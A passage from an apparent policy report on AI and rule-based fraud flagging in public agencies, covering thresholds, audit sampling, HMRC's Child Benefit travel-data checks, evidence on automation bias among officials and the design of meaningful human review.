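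Overlap between checks weakens otherwise sensible rules, such as flagging only cases that fail at least three checks. If twenty checks each wrongly fail 1% of sound cases, this rule would flag about 0.1% of sound cases when the checks are independent, but 1% when they overlap completely. Counting separate sources of evidence works better than counting checks. An agency can also make each check stricter. If each wrongly fails only 0.05% of sound cases, twenty together cannot flag more than 1%, whatever the overlap, although stricter checks miss more irregular cases. Either way, the agency should run the whole agent on cases it knows are sound and count the flags, because nobody can work out the overlap from the list of checks.

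### Choosing a threshold

Most systems give each case a score or confidence level, and the agency decides how high it must be to flag the case. In tests on money-laundering alerts, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found that simple rules caught 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they flagged were suspicious. A language model without access to retrieved evidence caught 60%, and 31% of the alerts it flagged were suspicious. Which method is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a wrong flag.

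Let *R* be the staff cost of reviewing a flag, *W* the harm done if the flag is wrong, and *M* the loss that the review prevents if the case is irregular. For a case with probability *p* of being irregular, the review saves *pM* on average and costs *R* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Flagging is worthwhile when:

*p* > (*R* + *W*) / (*M* + *W*)

Suppose a review takes $50 of staff time, a wrong flag causes the recipient $150 worth of trouble and delay, and reviewing an irregular case prevents a loss of $850. The threshold for flagging a case is then a 200/1,000, or 20%, chance that it is irregular. If the agency stops the payment during the review, and the recipient misses the rent as a result, the harm of a wrong flag rises to $1,150 and the threshold to 1,200/2,000, or 60%. The same system therefore needs a much higher threshold for stopping a payment than for asking a clerk to review the case.

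*Agentic Commerce Bench* used two thresholds of this kind, allowing its detector to send up to 10% of legitimate sessions to review and to block about 1%. In three runs the detector flagged 6.5% to 7.6% of legitimate sessions, within the limit, but it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Many legitimate sessions shared the highest possible score, so the only cutoff certain to stay under 1% would have blocked nothing. The problem is worse when an agent labels cases high, medium or low, because the agency then has only two possible cutoffs.

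The formula also assumes that *p* is a real probability, so about 200 of every 1,000 past cases that scored 0.2 should have proved irregular. An agent's "high risk" label needs the same check against past outcomes before anyone uses it to set a threshold.

The threshold applies to the least suspicious case that the agency flags, and the average hit rate doesn't show how likely that case is to be a hit. Half of the returns that the IRS selected with its widened identity theft filter in 2024 were not found legitimate, but if returns were otherwise similar from year to year, at most 38% of the returns that the widening added were worth selecting.

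Staff time also limits how many flags an agency can review. At half an hour each, the 58,500 flags in the first example would occupy about 18 people for a year. An agency with five reviewers can either raise the threshold or let flags pile up, and if payments stay frozen in the meantime, the backlog causes most of the harm. Raising the threshold is usually better, but the agency should estimate how many irregular cases it will miss as a result.

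### Checking cases that nobody flagged

Investigators can find out whether flagged cases were irregular, but not how many irregular cases went unflagged, so their results can't be used to calculate the catch rate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a study of basketball refereeing, gives the standard example: researchers can observe how defendants behave after a court releases them, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

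The gap gets worse if the agency trains its next system on the results. Suppose it investigates only suppliers less than two years old. All the fraud it finds will be by young suppliers, so the next model will give them higher scores. The hit rate may look steady for years while an old supplier sends false invoices every month. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a model for recognizing cyber crime that was trained on cases from a keyword search instead of a random sample. The paper's method reuses the cases investigators have already checked and adds others until the whole sample is representative, which costs less than starting again.

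The remedy is to check a large random sample of unflagged cases. In the million-payment example, the system leaves 941,500 payments unflagged, of which 1,000 are irregular. A random sample of 300 will probably contain none of those. By the rule of three, the agency could then conclude only that up to 1% of the unflagged payments, about 9,400, might be irregular. The system's catch rate could then be as low as 49%, although it is actually 90%. A sample of 3,000 would turn up about three irregular payments, which would place the catch rate between roughly 77% and 98%. Checking this larger sample would add about 5% to the 58,500 reviews the agency already has to do.

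Sampling only unflagged cases takes somewhat less work than sampling from all cases. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) calculates that when a system has flagged 30% of cases, checking 300 unflagged cases is as informative as checking 431 drawn from all cases. For a system that flags 6%, the saving is only about 6%. Where possible, the agency should check the sampled cases using its own records, because the people in them have given it no reason to write to them.

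### The British child benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, had most of these problems with a data match that involved no AI agent. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (June 2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most people who move abroad lose their entitlement, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it depends on parents to report the move. In a 2024 pilot, it sent a random sample of 200,000 claimants' records to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and identified 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

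The two departments knew that the travel data could not prove where anyone lived. The data recorded intended journeys, including flights that people had canceled, and for the pilot they covered only air travel. After removing 79 matches for other reasons, such as the claimant's death, HMRC therefore had experienced staff look up the remaining 4,183 in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which records employees' wages and tax. If a claimant was still working in Britain, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. It suspended payment to the other 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence.

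The pilot found 2,245 ineligible claimants, which is 61% of the 3,656 enquiries, or 54% of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated. Because the sample of 200,000 was random, its results can also be used in the hit-rate formula. The ineligible claimants made up 1.1% of the sample, and the match wrongly picked out 1,938 other people, about 1% of the rest. The true base rate may be higher than 1.1%, because HMRC investigated only people the match had picked out.

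**What changed before the rollout.** HMRC had planned to use tax credit staff experienced in compliance work, but they were delayed, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check takes judgment, because a wage record can belong to a company director or someone with an international employer. HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff, so it moved it from the start of the process to the end, after the suspension. It also sent people who had traveled to the European Economic Area an untested 14-page form with 73 questions, while the pilot's form had 14 questions.

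The search period also grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years, though nobody at HMRC had decided this. Staff noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of records that matched was about the same as before. The longer period picked up old absences, including some from before the child was born.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in each. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as of April 2026 with those of the pilot. Percentages in the table are shares of the matches investigated.

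| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The dropped PAYE check doesn't explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom that check removed. Moving the check did change who lost money while HMRC investigated. Of the families whose payments stopped, 39% were eligible in the pilot (1,411 of 3,656) and 59% in the rollout (14,156 of 23,794). An upfront check might have spared about 5,300 families the suspension, though it would not have helped most self-employed parents, whom PAYE doesn't cover.

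HMRC attributes the lower percentage to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some people counted as eligible may not be. The longer search period is another plausible cause.

The "ineligible" count is uncertain too, because HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January about 5,600 cases in which nobody had responded and HMRC deemed the family to have left. A family might not reply because it has emigrated or because it has moved across town. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, HMRC reversed about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility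 on appeal.

Northern Ireland had the worst results. A family could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home, and the data would show only the departure. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September, Marks (2026) reported that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible. A senior HMRC official told the committee that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 was probably enough. If the error rate was close to 90%, well over 100 of those claimants would have been eligible, and a table of results by region would have shown it.

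HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. Neither figure subtracts the cost of running the checks and repairing the damage. The £60 million works out at roughly £6,300 for each of about 9,500 ineligible claims, or four and a half years of benefit for one child, so the estimate presumably includes several years of payments that HMRC believes would otherwise have continued.

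The harm from wrong flags is harder to price. Before the rollout, HMRC judged that the checks would place a "small additional" administrative burden on eligible claimants, who would make up less than 1% of recipients (1% of the 6.9 million families is 69,000). By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each, and it cited the low total as evidence about claimants' experience. Spread across all 14,156 eligible families, the compensation comes to 23 pence each, so an agency that used its compensation bill as *W* in the threshold formula would count wrong flags as causing almost no harm.

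HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week, raised to 100 in late April. It restored the upfront PAYE check, added ferry and rail data, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had traveled to Ireland, and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. A separate team checked the handling of every case. By July 27 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so the pace must have risen well above 100 a week. Marks now expects the whole program to save less than the roughly £350 million over five years that the government first announced.

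### Why the published counts differ

The National Audit Office said in a press release that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" genuine claimants. The Detail reported around 13,700 for the same set of 23,794 suspensions.

The lower count apparently includes only the 8,829 people in the table who proved their eligibility. It leaves out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the late PAYE check, although their payments had also stopped and, as far as HMRC could tell, they were eligible too. Adding them gives 14,156. The split between the two groups is also uncertain. In *Child Benefit*, an answer to a parliamentary question in January, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said that HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by the PAYE check from people cleared by their own evidence.

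The figure of 13,700 comes from a letter Marks sent in March, when about 500 cases were still open. By late July, his count had reached 14,400, with about 100 cases open. The July count is the best available number of wrongly suspended families, at 61% of 23,800.

Two other figures are still in circulation. In November 2025 HMRC reported that it had restored more than 3,600 payments, which was the total up to then. In January it reported 17,048, or 71% of enquiries. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC explained in the March letter that this figure mistakenly included cases it had assessed but never opened.

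### Moving from a pilot to full use

The pilot tested a process that HMRC then did not use. An agency can avoid this with four routine arrangements, and the British case shows the purpose of each.

One named official should be responsible for the checks, with authority over the data, the staffing and the letters, because the damage came from the combination. Temporary staff might have been acceptable with a simpler check, as might a late check without immediate suspension. HMRC's internal auditors found that the checks had no senior responsible owner and no forum to approve the move to full use. Staff decided to move the PAYE check and lengthen the form at a workshop in May 2025, and told the National Audit Office they had felt empowered to do this.

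**Approval of every change.** The owner should approve in writing any difference from what the pilot tested, and decide whether it needs a new test. For an agent, that includes a new model version, an edited prompt or an added tool. Written approval alone would not have caught the five-year search period, because nobody had proposed it, so a program should also compare each run's settings with the approved ones and block the run if they differ. The government board that approved the data sharing now makes agencies declare variations once a year, but that could be too late, since HMRC's first rollout was halted three months after launch.

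An agency should cap the number of new cases it opens, and raise the cap only after it has resolved an earlier group of cases and compared them with the pilot. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and nearly 22,000 in the next seven. Claimants had a month to answer, so HMRC sped up before it could know much about the early results.

A rule to stop if the hit rate falls too low can mislead badly if the rate is based only on closed cases. Eligible families answered quickly, while most findings of ineligibility came months later. The ineligible share of closed cases in the same group of families rose from 8% in December to 41% in February, according to Marks's figures. In December, with 1,000 people found ineligible and 10,000 cases open, HMRC could have known only that the final figure would be between about 4% and 46% of the 23,800 families, barring appeals. The same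 caution applies to the restart. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, but only about 650 of the 4,100 cases had closed.

A sounder rule is to follow a fixed group of matches until every case is resolved. If 54% of matches in the pilot proved irregular, an agency could follow 200 random matches and stop the program if fewer than 94 prove irregular. If the true rate is still 54%, the agency has about a 2% chance of stopping the program needlessly. If the rate has fallen to 38%, the agency will almost certainly stop it.

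Because that takes months, the agency also needs a quicker signal. HMRC could have run the PAYE check on the 219 enquiries from the first week. At the rate it later found, this would have identified nearly 50 families with a parent working in Britain before any of them replied. Telephone calls were another early sign. The number of calls stayed at or below 10% of active enquiries until the week of September 29, when it reached 13%. A rule to pause above 10% would have prevented about 14,000 of the suspensions. That threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, so the owner has to write one down before the first letter goes out.

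Testing causes delay, which costs money, and the National Audit Office itself warns that HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods. But a short delay costs fairly little. Paying 9,000 ineligible families for eight more weeks, at the rate for one child, comes to about £2 million, which HMRC could try to recover.

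## What officials do when a system flags a case

For a given hit rate, the harm from wrong flags depends on how the reviewing officials handle them. If 85% of flags are wrong, the system may still be tolerable when officials recognize most of the wrong ones, but when they approve every flag, everyone wrongly flagged is affected. Most research on how officials respond to flags has used scoring models or pre-written advice, and hardly any has used AI agents.

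### Four responses to a flag

Suppose a system flags the cleaning firm's second March payment as a duplicate, but the file contains a work order for a second building. An official who freezes the payment anyway shows *automation bias*, which means following a recommendation despite contrary evidence. If the file instead contained the bookkeeper's reminder about an unpaid invoice, freezing the payment would be *justified reliance*, and dismissing the flag would be *unjustified rejection*. One cause of unjustified rejection is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. *Selective adherence* means following a flag more readily because it fits a belief or stereotype, for example that foreign-owned cleaning firms cheat.

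Researchers can rarely tell from a single decision which of these happened, so they have to compare groups. An official who freezes a real duplicate may have read the file or just clicked "approve". Freezing a valid payment isn't evidence of automation bias if the work order was in another department's files.

Researchers might give the same valid payment to 200 officials and show a flag to half of them. If 10 officials freeze the payment without the flag and 40 freeze it with the flag, the flag caused about 30 of the freezes. The researchers then repeat the test with a payment that really is a duplicate.

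| Response | Pattern that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Justified reliance | Officials act on right flags far more often than on wrong ones |
| Automation bias | A wrong flag leads officials to act against evidence they would otherwise have heeded |
| Selective adherence | Changing only the owner's name changes how often officials follow the flag |
| Unjustified rejection | Officials dismiss right flags that the file supports |

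Most experiments test only for errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, where an official overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a fraud unit, that would mean staff stop checking unflagged payments.

### The Dutch experiments

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

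In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from an expert. The second, with 904 participants, found the same, but people followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence did not differ significantly between predictions from the algorithm and the expert. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants were also no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and they showed no selective adherence.

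These experiments found no automation bias, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of it. They compared a system's advice with a human expert's, rather than with no advice, so they would have produced the same result if people followed bad advice from both equally often. That may be common. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whether or not it carried an AI label. The experiments could also have missed modest differences. Even if the researchers split participants evenly into two groups, 605 people are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more, and 1,345 only differences of about 8 or more.

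The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made these participants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. The civil servants may also have guessed what a question about a minority teacher was testing, or civil servants may differ from the earlier participants. Because the timing and the type of participant changed together, it is not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. The third experiment is therefore weak evidence of how officials behave when no scandal is in the news.

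In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a study of a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Relying on such agreement can be sensible. If an officer and a system are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree. This reasoning fails if the officer's judgment comes from a stereotype, which adds no evidence about the case.

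### Screeners with faulty risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment on officials at work. The county's hotline screeners decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, they also saw a model's score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the system marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

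Some database queries feeding the model wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the model was introduced.

Of the calls that the system marked as mandatory to investigate, screeners sent 66% for investigation. Of the marked calls that the corrected score would not have marked, they sent 57%. Screeners therefore overrode the system somewhat more often when it was wrong, but they still followed most of the wrong flags.

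The screeners did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored calls they were sent and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners chose well. When a displayed score was too high, the screeners mostly treated it as correct, except in the highest band. If fraud officials behaved the same way, they would catch many cases that the system had missed but dismiss too few of its wrong flags.

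One likely reason for the difference is that screeners could still open the county's records. If the system wrongly counts a family's past child-welfare cases as zero, the score falls, but the screener can see the cases in the records. When a score is too high, the records may not show the error.

The 57% is an imperfect measure of automation bias. The corrected score is only a prediction, and some families below the threshold did need a visit. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of these calls the screeners would have sent without a flag, because they couldn't reproduce the fault for the period before the model arrived. They could compare the two periods for calls that deserved the mandatory label. Screeners sent 58% of those calls before the model and 71% afterwards, so the model influenced their decisions without fully determining them.

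De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had access to the original records and had experience making these decisions without a score. It isn't clear that screeners hired later would do as well. An agency that introduces an AI agent has the same problem, because the first officials to review its flags know how to investigate a supplier from scratch, but their successors may never have done it.

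### What officials say they do

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in Britain and the United States. The sites used three tools, two of which used AI and one of which raised flags by fixed rules. Nine practitioners combined the tool's output with their own judgment, five largely ignored it, and one deferred to it. Some did more than one of these, so the counts add up to more than 13.

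The one who deferred used the rule-based tool. She said that flags wouldn't guide her decision. But when Snow described a child who had five flags, but whom she knew and had no worries about, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that her answer reflected caution rather than trust in the tool.

Practitioners who ignored a tool tended to understand it poorly, see little value in it and feel unable to get it corrected. One had visited a school about a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. Poor understanding may be common in fraud work too. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), only 6% of those surveyed felt completely confident explaining how AI models make anti-fraud decisions, although "completely" is a demanding standard.

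Snow's sample of thirteen people is too small to show how common each response is. Five of them worked at sites that weren't yet using the tool, so they described what they expected to do. Automation bias is also hard to detect in interviews, since a person who overlooks contrary evidence is unlikely to report having done so.

### Caseworkers with wrong suggestions

In the recent experiment closest to government case review, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a language-model chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test beforehand, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

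The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers scored 49% alone and 70% with a chatbot, averaged over all accuracy levels. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 30%. Roughly six in ten of the people who would have answered correctly therefore gave a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. (Only four easy questions appeared with wrong suggestions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

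The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they could have scored 100% by copying every suggestion.

Both kinds of error occurred because caseworkers couldn't tell whether their chatbot was good or bad. They said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and the rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). More trust would have helped caseworkers with a good chatbot but hurt those with a bad one.

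The test differs from fraud review in three ways. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits and don't decide claims, the suggestions were not flags, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. An official who has the payment records and time to read them should catch more errors. But 37% of the caseworkers failed a difficult attention check, and Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job.

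Staff can also stop using a tool. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, caseworkers' use of a benefits chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The decline might reflect aversion to the chatbot, or the caseworkers might have learned the answers.

### Why following a flag can be the safe choice

Psychology only partly explains how officials handle flagged cases, because they also respond to workload, targets and the risk of blame. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners who rely too much on a risk score, or look for familiar patterns of fraud, are behaving predictably under pressure.

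**Workload.** If five reviewers had to clear all 58,500 flags from the earlier example in a year, they could spend about eight minutes on each. If finding the work order takes fifteen minutes, most officials won't find it, however skeptical they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people doing a simple task corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work.

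Agencies often make it more work to override a system than to agree with it, as Allegheny County did by requiring a supervisor's approval. Wrongly overriding the system could leave a child in danger, so the rule has a purpose, but it can also discourage busy officials from disagreeing. AI tools may not free up time for the extra work. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that they can add to public employees' administrative work and erode the institutional knowledge employees need to spot mistakes.

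Performance targets can encourage officials to defer to a system even when no one tells them to. If managers count cases closed per day, approving the system's recommendation is the quickest way to meet the target. If they report the amount of money flagged or stopped, every override reduces the figure. Managers can add to the pressure by presenting the system as neutral. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) identifies this as a hazard with Avola, a decision-support tool for welfare caseworkers. Caseworkers have the final say according to the official description, but they may see the tool as simply implementing the law. The paper describes what could go wrong but does not measure how often it does.

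Officials risk more blame for dismissing a correct flag than for following a wrong one. If an official dismisses a flag on a supplier who turns out to be a fraudster, the file shows the warning and who dismissed it. An official who follows a wrong flag delays the supplier's payment by some weeks, and the supplier may never learn why.

Let *D* be the blame an official expects for dismissing a flag that proves right, and *F* the blame for following one that proves wrong. If *p* is the chance that the flag is right, an official who wants only to avoid blame will follow it when:

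*p* > *F* / (*D* + *F*)

If *D* is nine times *F*, the official follows any flag with more than a 10% chance of being right. In the earlier example of a missed rent payment, stopping the payment was worthwhile for the agency only above 60%. The official would therefore follow a flag with a 15% chance of being right, which is far below the agency's threshold. This official may have read the whole file and judged the odds correctly, so training in how to weigh evidence would not change the decision.

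There is little direct evidence for the blame explanation. Snow's cautious practitioner and the Allegheny screeners both fit it, since the screeners corrected scores that were too low much more than scores that were too high. But the missing records explain the screeners' behavior at least as well. Officials can also be blamed for wrong flags. HMRC's chief executive had to answer to MPs for them after the British child benefit checks, and an HMRC official today may worry more about suspending an honest family's benefit than about missing a dishonest family.

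Having to answer for decisions can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect depends on whether officials expect to answer for acting on wrong flags as well as for missing fraud, or only for missing fraud.

### When the flag comes with a case file

An agent's case file gives officials a finished explanation for a flag, which a score alone does not. Officials will probably defer more to the file than to the score, but this is an inference. No published experiment appears to have given fraud officials the same flags in both forms and counted how many wrong flags they followed in each.

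Several experiments on written explanations support the worry about deference, though only indirectly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led participants to rely more on its predictions without meaningfully improving accuracy. Participants were less likely to outperform the AI when they saw a persuasive explanation than when they saw a neutral one or the prediction alone. They also took longer to decide, so a long review doesn't prove that an official examined the case critically.

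*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made participants more likely to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice, which is what would protect people from wrong flags. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

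*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the best counter-evidence, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they answered correctly in 27.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong. When they also saw an explanation by a language model, that figure rose to 47.5%, and they agreed more often with the AI's correct answers. Their overall accuracy with the explanation was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

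These results are compatible if the effect depends on how easily a reader can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can sometimes spot a bad argument without outside information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than solving the task alone.

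An official can easily check a wrong amount in a case file if it links to the invoice, but if the file leaves out a work order, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Such omissions are a realistic concern. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, found that language models could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better, but complex cases are also the ones officials most want summarized.

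In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when they had sources to consult. An agent that removes contradictions from a file before delivering it may therefore make its errors harder to notice.

One evaluation did involve an agent investigating fraud cases. The agent could disagree with a classifier's verdict and explain why in writing. According to *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a coherent rationale was "a source of misplaced confidence" and not a sign of better judgment. The paper recommends studying reliance on a system's output separately from reliance on its explanation. For instance, an official might distrust the classifier's score but still believe the agent's explanation of it.

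Showing a score without an explanation also has drawbacks. The Allegheny screeners saw no explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether one would have helped. If screeners had seen the model's inputs, they might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the inputs and stopped opening the original records.

### How often officials defer

Rates of deference vary widely across jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Deference was much higher in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference*, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings that were sometimes deliberately wrong. Wrong ratings cut inexperienced readers' share of correct answers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers'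 share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Much of the evidence came from online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for fraud units, but an official with eight minutes per flag and a daily target also has an incentive to finish quickly.

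It is also uncertain how well results from one kind of task apply to another. The Allegheny model predicted what might happen to a child, which nobody could check when the call came in. A duplicate payment would already have happened, so officials can usually confirm it or rule it out from the records. Fraud officials can therefore catch errors more easily than the Allegheny screeners could, provided they have access to the records and time to check them. Intent to deceive is harder to establish, and an official may have little evidence beyond the AI agent's account.

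Officials do not always defer to a system. Allegheny screeners rejected a third of the "mandatory" flags, even though each rejection needed approval. But the same screeners followed most of the wrong flags, which undercuts the claim that officials will catch a system's errors. The VA said that its staff had reviewed every contract decision several times, but it did not give the share of wrong flags that those reviews caught.

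An agency can estimate the minimum extent of deference by comparing the share of flags that officials uphold with the share that are correct. If officials uphold 90% of flags, but a separate investigation of a random sample finds that only 15% are correct, then officials wrongly upheld at least 75% of all flags. The investigators need to be people who haven't seen the officials' decisions. If the agency counts every upheld flag as correct, both figures will be 90% and the comparison won't reveal any wrongly upheld flags.

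## Designing human review of flags

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and concludes that the advisers could not intervene meaningfully.

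### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meaningful only if the official can discover that a flag is wrong and reject it. The official needs access to the source records, enough time, competence and the power to reject the flag, and must face no penalty for a reasoned override.

Reviewers need access to the ledger, invoices and correspondence, as well as the agent's case file. They also need to be able to investigate a supplier without a flag to start from. The EDPS *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making* (2026) recommends periodically testing how staff decide without the system. Such tests would show whether newer officials have learned to work without it.

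Officials who can reject a flag should also be able to stop the system. If ten flags in a row depend on the same outdated address, halting the run does more good than rejecting each flag. The checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says staff should be able to use it without fear of reprisal.

Performance targets can undermine human review. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Employees were supposed to check debt notices before they went out, but according to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and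 they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a fraud unit's managers want large savings, its reviewers will probably put savings ahead of fairness too.

A perfunctory review can also change a decision's legal status. Under British data protection law, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a token gesture or rubber stamp is not enough.

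### What the time costs

Reviewing the 58,500 flags from the million-payment example at 30 minutes each takes 29,250 hours a year, or 18 people. At five minutes each, it takes 4,875 hours, or three people, so agencies will be tempted to choose the shorter review.

Suppose the reviewers reject 60% of the 49,500 wrong flags. The agency still acts on the other 19,800. Even if the reviewers uphold all 9,000 correct flags, more than two-thirds of the cases the agency acts on have nothing wrong with them. To bring that share down to half, the reviewers would have to reject 82% of the wrong flags.

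Whether the longer review is worth paying for depends on how much harm is done by acting on a wrong flag. At the earlier rate of $50 per half hour, the longer review costs about $2.4 million more than the five-minute review. If the harm is $1,150 per person, as with the missed rent payment, the longer review has to spare about 2,100 more people to break even, or 4% of those wrongly flagged. If the harm is $150, it has to spare 16,250 more, or a third of those wrongly flagged.

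Producing fewer wrong flags often takes less work than catching them in review. Cutting the share of sound payments flagged from 5% to 2.5% would prevent 24,750 wrong flags and save 12,375 hours of review. EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until it is fixed. The system in the example would fail that test, because perfect reviewers would reject 85% of its flags. The standard seems too strict for flags that only lead a clerk to open a ledger, but it is about right for flags that stop a payment.

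### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

One way to limit deference is to have the official look at the records and write down a provisional view before opening the case file. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites earlier research finding that this kind of design reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three such designs failed, particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

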